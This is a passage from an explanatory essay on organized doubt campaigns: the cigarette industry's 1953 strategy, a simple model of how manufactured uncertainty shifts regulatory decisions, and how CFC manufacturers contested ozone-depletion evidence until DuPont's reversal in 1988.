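# Organized doubt campaigns against ozone and climate evidence, and whether AI risk disputes resemble them

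## What separates a doubt campaign from scientific disagreement?

A doubt campaign is an organized, funded effort to make evidence of harm look too uncertain to justify regulation. Two well-documented examples concern the atmosphere. From 1974 the makers of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once used in spray cans, refrigerators, foams and solvents, contested evidence that their products destroy stratospheric ozone, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. From 1989 companies tied to fossil fuels contested evidence that burning coal, oil and gas warms the planet by adding gases such as carbon dioxide, which absorb heat rising from the Earth's surface and send part of it back down. Governments agreed to limit ozone-destroying chemicals in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and greenhouse gases in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997.

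People have since compared disputes over AI risk to both the ozone and climate campaigns. Judging those comparisons requires a way to tell a doubt campaign from ordinary scientific disagreement. The fullest record for developing one comes from an older case, the American cigarette industry.

### The cigarette makers' choice in 1953

Between 1950 and 1952, researchers published population studies and animal experiments linking smoking to cancer, and mass-circulation magazines carried the news. In December 1953 Paul Hahn, the president of American Tobacco, sent telegrams inviting the heads of the other big cigarette companies to a meeting. All but Liggett's came to the Plaza Hotel in New York on December 14, along with representatives of the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. Liggett's managers thought it better "to ignore the whole controversy." This account comes from proposed findings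 that the US Department of Justice (2003) compiled for a racketeering suit against the companies. It presents one side's case, though it quotes the companies' own documents at length.

John Hill, who led the public relations firm, thought it would be shortsighted for the executives to attack the researchers or simply declare cigarettes safe, as the historian Allan Brandt recounts in *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century*, an extract from a 2007 book. Hill distrusted advertising because everyone knows that advertisers are self-interested. Science had a reputation for disinterest, so his staff looked for scientists who already doubted the link, especially critics of statistical methods and people with other theories about what causes cancer. On December 24 the firm proposed that the companies sponsor research jointly, and on December 28 the executives accepted.

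On January 4, 1954, tobacco companies ran a full-page advertisement called "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in 448 newspapers. They announced a Tobacco Industry Research Committee and promised to pay for research into tobacco and health. They said that lung cancer had many possible causes, that the authorities did not agree on which was to blame, that no proof implicated smoking, and that the statistics could equally well point to other aspects of modern life. They also said they believed their products were harmless, but most of the text concerned open questions. The drafting was careful. For example, an early version said the doctors behind the mouse experiments had "unquestioned professional standing," and Trinity College's *Conspiring to Fight Science*, a teaching page on the episode, notes that an editor cut "unquestioned."

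Each manufacturer pledged a quarter of a cent, plus half as much again, for every thousand cigarettes it had produced in 1953. The committee approved a first budget of $1.2 million, and a Hill & Knowlton man served as its secretary. According to the US Department of Justice, the companies had paid about $473 million into the committee's general fund by October 1999. About $18 million more went to "Special Projects," for which committees of industry representatives, including lawyers, picked scientists likely to help the industry in court and before regulators.

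Two later internal documents describe the approach more bluntly. A 1969 Brown & Williamson marketing proposal, which SourceWatch transcribes in *Smoking and Health Proposal*, contains the line "Doubt is our product" and calls doubt the best means of competing with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. The memo is unsigned, but SourceWatch guesses that a marketing supervisor named Robert Pittman wrote it. In 1972 Fred Panzer, who worked in public relations for the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body, wrote to the institute's president that the industry had followed a single "holding strategy" for nearly twenty years. In the passage SourceWatch reproduces, he described it as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it."

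Tobacco may not have been the first industry to work this way. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, a study of the sugar industry's internal documents, reports that sugar companies set up a research foundation in 1943, eleven years before the cigarette makers' committee, and that the committee then hired the foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett. Hockett could have brought the sugar industry's methods with him, but his hiring doesn't show how much of Hill's plan came from sugar, since Hill & Knowlton had drawn up the plan before the committee existed.

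### Three marks, and why each is weak alone

A workable definition of a doubt campaign has three parts. The campaign is organized and funded, its sponsors want to delay regulation, and they either tell the public things that conflict with what they know or hide who is paying.

Funding and organization alone are weak evidence of a doubt campaign, because nearly all science has both. Governments, charities and well-intentioned companies all pool funds for research. A scientist who took a grant from the tobacco committee could still do sound work, and some industry-funded objections turn out to be correct.

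Wanting delay is also common and often respectable. A legislator may think a rule too expensive, or expect a cheaper substitute in a few years, and say so openly. The well-known tobacco case fits the definition imperfectly. Hill & Knowlton's early planning memo treats smokers' confidence as the industry's one problem, and the government's lawyers described the companies' overriding aim as protecting profits and avoiding lawsuits. Their filing also lists fending off regulation as one purpose of the companies' later denials that nicotine is addictive.

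The conflict between public and private statements looks the most damning of the three, but it also needs care, because a company is thousands of people and one worried memo does not establish what its management believed. The objectives filed next to the 1969 proposal call the link between smoking and cancer a "false conviction," and the proposal itself refers to putting across the "real facts," so its writers may have thought their product safe. A stronger document is a July 1963 memo by Addison Yeaman, Brown & Williamson's general counsel, about the report on smoking that the US Surgeon General would publish the next year. According to PBS's summary, Yeaman thought it highly likely that cigarettes would be shown to cause cancer, though this was still a lawyer's forecast.

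Hidden payment is ambiguous in the same way. In 1978 the mathematician Theodore Sterling published an article arguing that the emphasis on smoking drew attention away from toxic exposures at work. The article did not mention Sterling's financial tie to the tobacco industry, which came out later. Readers should have known about the money, but workplace exposures do cause lung disease, and the question was fair whoever paid for it.

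These marks are much harder to explain away when they appear together. Someone who sincerely doubts a finding has no reason to tell colleagues one thing and newspapers another, and someone who opposes a rule because of its cost has no need to pose as neutral in a scientific debate. Few innocent explanations remain when a group of companies does these things jointly, for years, on a matter that threatens its sales. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (2006), Judge Gladys Kessler accepted most, but not all, of the government's case against the cigarette makers and found Liggett not liable. An appeals court affirmed the ruling in part in 2009.

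Kessler's opinion also shows how a doubt campaign can run alongside a real scientific disagreement. She found that scientists had not reached a consensus between 1953 and 1964, and that the 1964 Surgeon General's report represented one. The companies' January 1954 statement that the authorities did not agree was therefore roughly true. Kessler still dated the start of their joint campaign of false denial to the 1950s, because they already recognized the link in internal documents. The companies could describe the state of the field accurately and still misrepresent what they themselves thought.

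The disagreement began as an honest one. In written testimony for the government in the same case, Brandt described how doctors had puzzled over lung cancer since the 1930s. The disease was almost unknown as a cause of death in 1900, but by 1935 it was killing an estimated 4,000 Americans a year, and the estimates nearly tripled over the next decade. Yearly cigarette consumption rose from about 49 per person in 1900 to more than 1,300 in 1930. Some doctors blamed smoking, while others pointed to X-rays and better diagnosis, people living long enough to develop the disease, or cars and asphalt.

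These ideas were testable. Better diagnosis, for example, should raise the count among smokers and nonsmokers alike, so comparing the two groups at the same hospitals bears directly on that idea. Disagreement of this kind tends to narrow as results come in, because people with rival theories care which one is right. The cigarette makers' position hardly moved. By the Justice Department's account, they were still calling the matter an open question more than forty years after the Frank Statement, although the evidence had changed enormously.

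A scientist can sincerely reject a consensus for an entire career, which complicates this test. Hill's staff looked for such people. A doubter whose views appear in an industry pamphlet may be sincere, so the term "doubt campaign" properly describes what the sponsors do and leaves the scientist's sincerity open. In the testimony, Brandt took the existence of a controversy for granted and asked who the parties were, what interests they had, what stood in the way of settling it and who would gain if it were settled. The European Environment Agency similarly advises people who use risk data to investigate the sources of an apparent controversy. Answers to those questions can expose a campaign, but whether any particular objection is correct remains a scientific matter.

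### Why a demand for certainty favors delay

Unlike flat denial, the request for more research was something nobody could refute, because more research is always possible. Freudenburg, Gramling and Davidson (2008) explain in *Scientific Certainty Argumentation Methods (SCAMs)* that scientists can show a claim is false but cannot prove one true beyond all doubt, and that most findings involve probabilities and ambiguities. If an agency may not impose a rule until the evidence is unambiguous, opponents no longer need to win the scientific argument. They only have to keep pointing at whatever remains unresolved, a tactic the three sociologists call surprisingly effective, and most rules will fail or wait, often for decades, while the profitable activity continues.

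Their evidence came from what they called an exploratory look at controversies that others had already documented. Cases chosen that way can show that the tactic exists and recurs, but not what share of all calls for certainty are tactical. Some calls surely reflect a misunderstanding of how science works, as the three also allow.

The tactic depends on what happens by default. On December 21, 2004, a US federal task force reported on whether to let Americans import prescription drugs from Canada. It "could not be sure" the drugs would be safe and recommended keeping the ban. The next day, the Forest Service decided that it could not be sure logging would harm the environment, and dropped a requirement for environmental impact statements in its forest plans. Freudenburg compared the two decisions in *SCAMming environmental policy*. Both agencies cited uncertainty, but one chose more caution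 and the other less, so uncertainty cannot have decided the outcomes. The decisions differed in which side had to supply the proof.

A commentary in Project Syndicate uses the London cholera outbreak of September 1854, which killed more than 500 people in ten days, to argue against delaying action. The physician John Snow mapped the affected households, traced the cases to one water pump and recommended removing its handle. Had officials insisted on certainty, they might have waited some thirty years for someone to identify the bacterium. The commentary credits the pump's closure with saving hundreds of lives, which is doubtful, since Snow conceded that the outbreak was already fading. Closing the pump was still the right decision on the evidence available, and it cost little.

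### What doubt does to a government's decision

The cheapness matters, because it means that good evidence short of proof was enough. A simple inequality captures the point. A government acts when

p × H > C

where p is the probability, as the government believes it, that the harm is real; H is the harm that action would avoid if it is; and C is what the government believes action would cost. The difference between the two sides is the government's perceived payoff, meaning what it thinks it stands to gain or lose by acting. That can differ from what the evidence implies, and the gap is where a doubt campaign does its work.

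Suppose a country is considering a ban on a wood preservative. The ban would cost $2 billion and, if the preservative is as dangerous as some studies suggest, would prevent $10 billion of harm. Ministers put the probability of danger at 30 percent, so the expected benefit is $3 billion and they favor the ban. The manufacturers then pay for conferences and advertisements that stress every gap in the studies, and the ministers' estimate falls to 15 percent. The expected benefit is now $1.5 billion, less than the ban would cost. No new evidence about the preservative has appeared, and the manufacturers haven't persuaded anyone that it is safe. They only had to push the estimate below 20 percent, where the expected benefit equals the cost.

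Doubt about the science is only one way to reverse the decision. Suppose the same country is considering a ban on a fuel additive, and its ministers are 80 percent sure the additive is dangerous. If it is, the ban would prevent $5 billion in harm, so the expected benefit is $4 billion. The ban would cost $3 billion, so they intend to go ahead. An industry study then puts the cost at $4.5 billion. If the ministers believe it, they drop the ban, even though they are still 80 percent sure the additive is dangerous.

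Governments rarely reason this neatly. The inequality leaves out who pays and who suffers, and it allows only a choice between acting now and never acting. Waiting can be sensible if a decisive study is due next year and little damage will occur in the meantime, which is an honest reason to ask for more research. Waiting becomes a worse option when the harm builds up or cannot be undone. Delay itself is valuable to an industry, and economists have modeled when it is worth the cost of manufacturing doubt.

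The harm a state can avoid by cutting emissions depends on what other states do, because CFCs and carbon dioxide spread through the whole atmosphere wherever they come from. In an invented example, a state would avoid $10 billion of harm if all its treaty partners cut emissions too, but only $2 billion if it cut alone, at a cost of $3 billion either way. If it puts the probability of the danger at 50 percent, joining a full treaty has an expected benefit of $5 billion, so it will sign, but acting alone has an expected benefit of only $1 billion, so it will not. If a doubt campaign then persuades the government of one large partner to stay out, and this halves the harm the treaty can avoid, the first state's expected benefit drops to $2.5 billion. That is less than its cost, so it withdraws too, although nobody there has changed their mind about the science. Conversely, if the large partner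 joins, even a state that puts the probability at 35 percent has reason to sign, because its expected benefit is $3.5 billion. Officials and economists produced real estimates of this sort for both Montreal and Kyoto.

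## How did CFC makers contest the ozone evidence from 1974 to 1985?

The chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland first linked CFCs to ozone loss in 1974, based on a calculation. Nobody had measured any damage to the ozone layer, and the chemistry implied that nobody would for years. The manufacturers used this lack of measurements to argue for waiting.

### Molina and Rowland's argument

CFCs react with almost nothing, which made them safe refrigerants but also meant that gas from a spray can stayed in the air. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock, using a detector he had invented, found traces of CFCs in the atmosphere and concluded that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still there. Rowland, at the University of California, Irvine, learned of these measurements at a meeting in 1972. Molina joined him the next year as a postdoctoral researcher and chose, from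 several projects, to find out what eventually happened to the gas. Rowland recalled in his Nobel lecture that neither of them had much experience with atmospheric chemistry.

Molina and Rowland began by looking for a "sink," meaning any process that removes CFCs from the air. Rain washes out many pollutants, but CFCs barely dissolve in water. Sunlight breaks up others, but CFCs do not absorb the wavelengths that reach the lower atmosphere. Hydroxyl, a reactive fragment of the water molecule, destroys much of what remains, but it cannot break apart a CFC molecule. CFCs therefore drift up into the stratosphere, which begins about 15 kilometers above the ground. At 20 to 40 kilometers, they meet ultraviolet light that ozone and oxygen filter out before it reaches lower altitudes, and this light splits off chlorine atoms. They calculated that the two main CFCs would last 40 to 150 years in the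 atmosphere.

The chlorine then destroys ozone (O₃) in a pair of reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen and chlorine monoxide (ClO). When the chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom, it gives up its oxygen, and the freed chlorine can attack another ozone molecule. *Fluorocarbons and the stratosphere* (Lubkin, 1975), a survey of the controversy for physicists, gives a figure of about 1,000 ozone molecules destroyed by each chlorine atom before the chlorine ends up in hydrogen chloride, a less reactive gas. Hydrogen chloride can sink out of the stratosphere, but hydroxyl can also break it up and release the chlorine again. Forecasts of ozone loss therefore depended heavily on how much hydroxyl the stratosphere held, which chemists knew only roughly.

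Nature published the paper in June 1974. Rowland predicted that if CFC releases continued at the 1972 rate, the world would eventually lose 7 to 13 percent of its ozone, which would let more ultraviolet light reach the ground and cause more skin cancer. When his wife asked him how the work was going, he replied, "Good, but it might be the end of the world," according to *F. Sherwood Rowland* (Finlayson-Pitts, Blake and Ravishankara, 2022).

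Ozone depletion was slow, which made the politics difficult. CFCs take years to reach the stratosphere, so ozone would keep falling for a decade or more after the last release, and some effect could last a century. The early damage was also too small to distinguish from natural variation. Guyford Stever, who chaired a federal science council, estimated the loss by 1975 at around 1 percent and possibly 2, while ozone over the middle latitudes varies by about 25 percent between seasons.

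### DuPont asks for three years

DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, so it led the response. The industry began by asking for proof. Harold Schiff, a chemist at York University in Toronto, recalled its claims that nobody had shown that CFCs reached the stratosphere, that they split there, or that the chlorine destroyed ozone. Sceptic Watch's *Ozone* (2012) quotes Schiff's words from *Merchants of Doubt*, a 2010 history by Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway.

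These were reasonable questions in 1974. Rowland himself remarked that when he and Molina published, no one had published a measurement of any chlorine compound in the stratosphere. Two groups soon sent up balloons and aircraft and found that CFCs thinned out with height much as the theory predicted. Alan Lazrus of the National Center for Atmospheric Research found that hydrogen chloride increased with height, which suggested that something was releasing chlorine in the stratosphere. According to Schiff, evidence had refuted all three claims by the end of 1976.

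Nineteen CFC manufacturers, six of them American, paid for some of the testing through the chemical makers' trade association, and Frank Bower of DuPont headed the panel that oversaw the research. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe 1997), a study of DuPont's strategy, puts the companies' contribution at $3 million to $5 million over several years. The federal government spent $14.2 million on related research in fiscal 1975 alone. Cigarette makers had set aside money for scientists likely to help them in court, but the CFC makers' program helped develop an instrument to look for chlorine monoxide in the stratosphere, where finding it would support Molina and Rowland.

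DuPont wanted regulators to wait two or three years while research continued. On June 30, 1975, it ran a nearly full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* saying it was "prepared to stop production of the offending compounds" if "reputable evidence" showed that some CFCs caused a health hazard by depleting ozone. The company added that no experiment had shown such depletion, and that even if the theory was right, nothing significant would happen during the three years the research would take.

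The claim about experiments was accurate, and the one about the next three years was probably close to accurate, but both left out the delay between releasing CFCs and the damage to ozone. By Molina and Rowland's figures, the atmosphere already held about five years' worth of CFC production at the current rate. Three more years would increase that amount by more than half, and most of the added gas would do its damage decades later. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the government, warned in July 1975 that anyone who waited for a directly measured loss of ozone would be too late to prevent a worse one. Rowland replied that the industry's belief in the safety of CFCs was also a hypothesis, with no data behind it.

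DuPont also warned about cost. In 1975 a spokesman estimated that industries directly relevant to CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed more than 200,000 people. These figures describe the size of the businesses that made or used the chemicals. A ban would have cost less, because people would still have bought refrigerators and deodorant. *Economic Impact Assessment of a Chlorofluorocarbon Production Cap* (Palmer and Quinn, 1981), a study for the research organization RAND, estimated that holding American production at its 1980 level would cost the economy up to $342 million over the decade. A cap is far milder than a ban, so this estimate doesn't refute DuPont's figures, but it suggests they were of little use to a legislator weighing a particular proposal.

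### Public relations and the attacks on Rowland

Spray can manufacturers made a cruder case than DuPont. *Global Spin* (Beder, 1997), a critical history of corporate public relations, quotes an account of an aerosol industry campaign that emphasized "knowledge gaps" and whose press releases became the basis for newspaper and magazine articles.

The industry also paid a British professor to tour the United States while the Academy was reviewing the evidence, according to LitCharts' *Merchants of Doubt*, a study guide to Oreskes and Conway's book. The blog Demon-Haunted World (2011) identifies him as Richard Scorer and names the Chemical Specialties Manufacturers Association as the organizer. Scorer told Americans that the atmosphere was too large for human activity to affect. This argument was weak because a catalyst works in tiny amounts. The tour was deceptive only if Scorer's audiences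 did not know who was paying for it.

Invitations for Rowland to give seminars dried up for almost ten years, and few students or postdoctoral researchers applied to work with him. Finlayson-Pitts and colleagues, two of them Rowland's colleagues at Irvine, mention industrial and political opposition, but also considerable skepticism among chemists about a scientist who argued for policy. Some of the coldness probably came from his own profession, without prompting from DuPont. Other attacks plainly came from the industry. *The man who helped alert the world to a looming disaster*, by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaigning group, cites the *New York Times* for the story that an article in the magazine *Aerosol Age* implied that Rowland and Molina were KGB agents.

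People often quote DuPont's chairman as having called the ozone theory "a science fiction tale." Greenpeace (1997) attributes the phrase to him, along with "a load of rubbish" and "utter nonsense," citing the July 16, 1975, issue of a trade magazine it calls *Chemical Weekly*. Greenpeace doesn't name the chairman, who was then Irving Shapiro. In EIA's version, "a senior DuPont official" spoke of "pure science fiction" soon after a DuPont advertisement that year. Most readers therefore know the remark secondhand, in fragments joined by ellipses, from campaigners opposed to the company, so it is best treated as Greenpeace's account of what a trade magazine reported.

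If Shapiro did say it, he was contradicting the tone of an advertisement from about two weeks earlier, in which his company promised to follow the evidence. But he was also telling the trade press that he thought the theory false. The cigarette makers, by contrast, publicly denied a link that they recognized in their own files. The remark is evidence that the chairman had made up his mind early, and it gives no sign that he privately believed Rowland.

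Shapiro's record on other issues was also less combative than the quotation suggests. He was a lawyer who thought the chemical industry's habit of fighting every environmental bill was counterproductive. In 1976 he had a senior executive work with Congress on the Toxic Substances Control Act, which required companies to test new chemicals at their own expense. Maxwell and Briscoe describe a company that supported environmental laws in general but resisted rules aimed at its own products.

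### The aerosol fight

The industry lost the argument over spray cans quickly. In June 1975, after a five-month study, a federal task force called CFC releases a "legitimate cause for concern." It recommended restrictions that could take effect by January 1978 if the Academy's study supported its findings. That same month Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its aerosols. Other big companies followed, putting up to 25 percent of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Legislators in a dozen states introduced bills. Oregon banned CFC aerosols, and New York required labels on them.

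The Academy upheld Molina and Rowland's conclusions in 1976. According to the Clinton White House, the United States and several other countries banned the sale of nonessential CFC aerosols in 1978. DuPont complained that the timetable left it with no short-term replacement to sell.

Raising doubt about the science was a poor defense of CFC spray cans because replacing them cost little. Manufacturers had other propellants, and shoppers could pick a different can before the chemistry was settled. In the inequality p × H > C, the cost C was so low that even a modest probability of harm justified acting. Spray cans also used about half of all the CFC-11 and CFC-12 produced, the two compounds Molina and Rowland had studied, so ending that use offered the largest cut as well as the cheapest.

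The unilateral American ban hurt DuPont's business for many years. American factories could make far more CFCs than they could sell, and inflation-adjusted prices stayed flat for more than a decade. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that American producers lost about 20 percent of the world market because of the ban. People at DuPont concluded that regulators had followed a public alarm that activists had distorted.

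Refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and solvents still used CFCs, because regulators had started with spray cans, where CFCs were easier to replace. European producers, such as Britain's ICI, also went on selling CFCs for spray cans, since their governments rejected the American approach. In November 1975 a member of Parliament asked Denis Howell, a British environment minister, what the government had concluded from the American research. Howell replied that his department was receiving the results and would consider them in its current appraisal (Hansard, 1975), a routine answer that lobbying isn't needed to explain. According to Physics Today, growth in other uses offset the fall in aerosols, and the world went on producing about a million tons of CFCs a year.

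### The Alliance and the falling estimates

Estimates of eventual ozone loss rose before they fell. The Academy's 1976 panel calculated 7.5 percent. In 1979 another panel, chaired by Schiff, put the figure at 16.5 percent, with half the loss expected in the next 30 years. Jacobs (1980), in *New assessments of ozone depletion*, reported the new figure alongside a British government study's conclusion that such estimates were of doubtful significance because scientists understood so little about ozone depletion.

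The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took the higher number seriously, and in 1980 it proposed to extend its rules beyond aerosols and eventually ban CFCs. DuPont responded by helping to found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, an industry coalition of major producers and users. Including users made political sense because a handful of chemical companies made CFCs, but many more firms bought them, and a ban would reach all of those firms' customers. The coalition still exists as the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy.

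By then chemists were already revising the forecast downward. In October 1981 the industry submitted a summary of the science, the Chemical Manufacturers Association's *The Chlorofluorocarbon Ozone Theory* (1981), to a United Nations committee on the ozone layer. It reported that current models predicted an eventual loss of 5 to 7 percent if CFC releases stayed at mid-1970s levels. The industry had an interest in a low forecast, but the Academy also lowered its estimates. Resources' *The chlorofluorocarbon problem* describes Academy studies that put the loss at about half the 1979 figure of 16.5 percent, or about 8 percent. Maxwell and Briscoe report that Academy publications of 1982 and 1983 put it at 2 to 4 percent, so the estimate probably came down in stages.

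Predictions of ozone loss fell after 1979 because laboratories remeasured several reactions that use up hydroxyl and found them faster than previously thought. Less hydroxyl in the lower stratosphere means that less chlorine escapes from hydrogen chloride, so each chlorine atom destroys less ozone. New measurements had also changed the predictions earlier. Within about a year of Molina and Rowland's paper, one had raised the predicted loss by a factor of about 1.4, and two others had then cut it roughly in half. A government that had relied on the 1979 number now had an honest reason to expect a quarter of that loss, or less.

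The scientists who had called the estimates of ozone loss uncertain were right, and so were the companies that repeated this. But the uncertainty meant that the loss could be larger than estimated as well as smaller. The models treated the stratosphere as a mixture of gases, although Molina and Rowland had pointed out in 1974 that almost nothing was known about how chlorine might react on the surface of particles there. Such reactions, on polar clouds, turned out to cause the Antarctic ozone hole that British scientists reported in 1985.

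The manufacturers also used real measurements to support a poor argument. Three groups of statisticians, one of them at DuPont, had found that global ozone rose slightly during the 1970s, and they could detect a trend as small as 1 or 2 percent per decade. The trade association called this an early warning system and wrote that it "allows regulatory decisions to be delayed" until the theory was firm or a significant decline appeared. Yet the models in its own submission estimated the loss through 1980 at 0.5 to 0.8 percent, too small for the system to detect. The lack of a measured decline was evidence against the 1979 report's estimate of a 2.1 percent loss to date, but it was consistent with both the newer models and no effect at all. Ozone would also keep falling for at least another decade after the loss became measurable, and the Academy's panel had warned in 1975 against waiting until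 then to act.

The submission again raised the possibility of a sink. Researchers had found unusual amounts of a likely breakdown product of CFC-11 in air that had passed over deserts, and the association proposed that sand might be destroying the gas. Early monitoring also suggested that CFC-11 lasted only half as long as the models assumed, which would mean that about half of it never reached the stratosphere. The association admitted that the margins of error were very large. Looking for sinks was sound science, and Molina and Rowland had begun by looking for them too. Studies, some by Molina and Rowland, ruled out additional sinks.

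The United States set no new limits on CFCs in the early 1980s, but it is hard to say how much the Alliance contributed to that. Estimates of ozone loss had fallen, the public had lost interest once spray cans stopped using CFCs, and the Reagan administration disliked new regulation. Maxwell and Briscoe even say that the industry no longer needed a lobbying group to discourage further rules.

### DuPont stops work on substitutes

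DuPont began looking for replacements for CFCs in the mid-1970s and stopped funding the search in the early 1980s. Accounts differ on why. Maxwell and Briscoe write that every candidate proved either too toxic or too costly. In a 1986 position statement, DuPont wrote that its research, published in 1980, had found several compounds that met its safety criteria and would suit some uses, but that neither the market nor regulation gave it a reason to commercialize them. Greenpeace argues that the company stopped because it knew the Reagan administration would not pressure it.

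All three explanations rest on the fact that customers would not pay more for a substitute while ordinary CFCs remained legal and cheap. DuPont had argued against the rules that would have changed this. Without those rules, companies had no reason to develop alternatives, and without alternatives, any future ban looked more expensive. In the inequality, delay kept C high. DuPont estimated in 1986 that, with the right incentives, it could sell substitutes in volume in about five years. On that estimate, a program begun when it published its findings in 1980 would have delivered them around 1985, the year scientists reported the ozone hole.

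## Why did CFC makers drop their resistance between 1986 and 1988?

In May 1985, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their Halley Bay station was falling each southern spring to about 40 percent below its 1960s level. No model had predicted this, and manufacturers had spent the previous few years citing shrinking forecasts of ozone loss. In September 1986, DuPont and its industry coalition, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, announced their support for international limits. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and in March 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

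The ozone hole looks like the obvious reason for the reversal, but scientists were still arguing about its cause when governments signed the treaty.

### A hole without an agreed cause

Joseph Farman, who led the British team, blamed CFCs from the start. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018) point out in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* that he had no proof. Other scientists suspected the solar cycle or the unusual weather over the pole. Four American teams went to Antarctica in 1986 and announced that October that their evidence fit neither the solar theory nor weather alone. They thought a chemical cause likely but did not name CFCs, according to *Our Fragile Atmosphere* (1986), an issue of the EPA's magazine, *EPA Journal*.

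The decisive evidence came from two NASA research planes that flew over Antarctica in August and September 1987, one of them carrying a Harvard instrument that measured chlorine monoxide. This compound forms in every proposed chain of reactions in which chlorine destroys ozone, but winds that only moved ozone around would not produce it. Inside the hole, the Harvard chemists found about 500 times the normal amount, and ozone fell where chlorine monoxide rose. Inert chlorine compounds turned out to become reactive on the surfaces of polar clouds. Chlorine monoxide molecules then pair up, sunlight splits the pairs, and the freed chlorine destroys more ozone.

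One set of these readings dates from September 16, 1987, the day 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. In *Studies on Ozone Destruction Expand Beyond Antarctic*, Zurer reported from a scientific meeting in Colorado that the debate about the cause of the ozone hole was over by May 1988. Some of the scientists who conceded there had insisted a year earlier that natural fluctuations could explain the hole.

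Historians disagree about how much the hole mattered to the treaty. The physicist Art Hobson, citing the memoir of the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, writes that it had no effect on the negotiations. Maxwell and Briscoe call it the political trigger. Both could be right, since diplomats may have set the hole aside as unexplained even though it had brought the press and the public back to the subject. In EPA Journal, the Alliance's chairman, Richard Barnett, an executive at an air-conditioning company, listed the "unexplained" Antarctic losses among the concerns his members recognized when they accepted limits.

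### DuPont recalculates

The industry's position had depended on the assumption that CFC sales would not grow. In the early 1980s, models predicted little ozone loss if CFC production stayed level, and DuPont's representatives repeatedly told meetings that the market was "mature." When the atmospheric chemist Ralph Cicerone said in a 1984 talk that it was growing, a DuPont manager told him his figures were scandalously wrong. Cicerone was right, according to Linden (1993), in *How the world waited too long to rescue the shield*. A trade journal had forecast growth of 4 to 5 percent a year, but output rose by about 7 percent a year, enough to double production in roughly a decade.

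In March 1986, EPA officials confronted the industry with three independent studies that projected growth in the CFC market. DuPont officials said they had not known before then that the market would grow, and one explained that production between 1980 and 1983 looked flat if you smoothed the data. That describes those years fairly, though they included a deep recession, but it was a poor reason for attacking Cicerone in 1984. Robert Watson, a NASA scientist who had believed the industry, later accused its representatives of "stating lies." This is the closest the ozone case comes to the cigarette makers' habit of denying in public what they accepted in private. But Linden cites no internal document in which DuPont forecast growth while denying it publicly, so the company may instead have made a self-serving misjudgment.

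In June 1986, two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, modeled ozone loss with CFC growth included. Steed was environmental manager of the Freon division, which made the company's CFCs, and McFarland was an atmospheric scientist. They used models and assumptions similar to those in a 1985 World Meteorological Organization report and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. They recommended holding production at its existing level, and senior managers agreed. DuPont waited for the Alliance to announce its change of position in September before revealing its own.

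Neither announcement conceded that CFCs were doing harm. Barnett wrote that the science did not demonstrate any actual risk from current use, but that large future increases would be unacceptable to later generations. The Alliance offered to accept a negotiated limit on the growth of production capacity, a weaker measure than a cut. DuPont supported a treaty to limit emissions but maintained that there was no immediate hazard.

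In its statement of September 26, DuPont still emphasized uncertainty but now used it to argue for limits. In 1975 the company had asked for two or three years of research, and in 1980 the Alliance had asked for at least three to five more. DuPont now expected that settling the main questions could take decades. Waiting three years adds little to the risk, but waiting decades while production grows adds a great deal. The company's models showed significant depletion if emissions reached three to five times their level at the time, which growth of 7 percent a year would produce in about 16 to 24 years.

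This reasoning was sound and supports the company's claim that it acted on evidence. However, the input that had changed most since 1980 was the sales forecast, and the world's largest CFC producer should have been among the first to anticipate the change.

### Three weeks in March 1988

Joseph Glas, who ran DuPont's Freon division, maintained that the company's position had evolved with the best available science, according to the abstract of his *Du Pont's position on CFCs*. The events of March 1988 are the sharpest test of this claim. The Montreal Protocol required countries to freeze CFC consumption at 1986 levels in July 1989, then cut it by 20 percent by mid-1993 and a further 30 percent by mid-1998. On March 4, DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to US senators that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions." He added that nobody had a measure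 of how much CFCs had contributed to any observed change in ozone. Greenpeace reproduces the letter in *Du Pont*, its attack on the company.

On March 15, 1988, the Ozone Trends Panel published its findings. NASA and other agencies had formed the panel in October 1986 after two alarming reports, one about the Antarctic hole and the other about satellite readings that showed ozone falling worldwide by about 1 percent a year. More than 100 scientists took part, and they reanalyzed nearly all the ozone measurements from satellites and ground stations rather than just reviewing published papers.

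The panel rejected the satellite result because earlier researchers had made unjustified assumptions about how fast a plate in the instruments had degraded in orbit. But ground stations showed a smaller loss that remained after the panel allowed for the solar cycle and other natural variation. Between 1969 and 1986, ozone over the northern middle latitudes, which include most of the United States and Europe, had fallen by 1.7 to 3.0 percent on a yearly average. The winter loss was 2.3 to 6.2 percent, more than the 0.8 to 2.0 percent most models had predicted.

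Watson, who chaired the panel, said it had concluded that man-made chlorine was primarily responsible for the Antarctic losses, and that CFCs and other gases might be "wholly, or in part" responsible for the decline in the north. A Canadian scientist, Wayne Evans, objected strongly to how the panel had corrected old ground measurements. But the panel had also rejected the finding that would have most helped advocates of regulation, so it is hard to accuse its members of looking for bad news.

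DuPont issued its new policy on March 24, nine days after the panel reported and less than three weeks after Heckert's letter. The company said it acted because the evidence had changed. Dwight Bedsole, a DuPont manager, told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial consequences that week, and Heckert said DuPont had not hesitated once hard evidence appeared.

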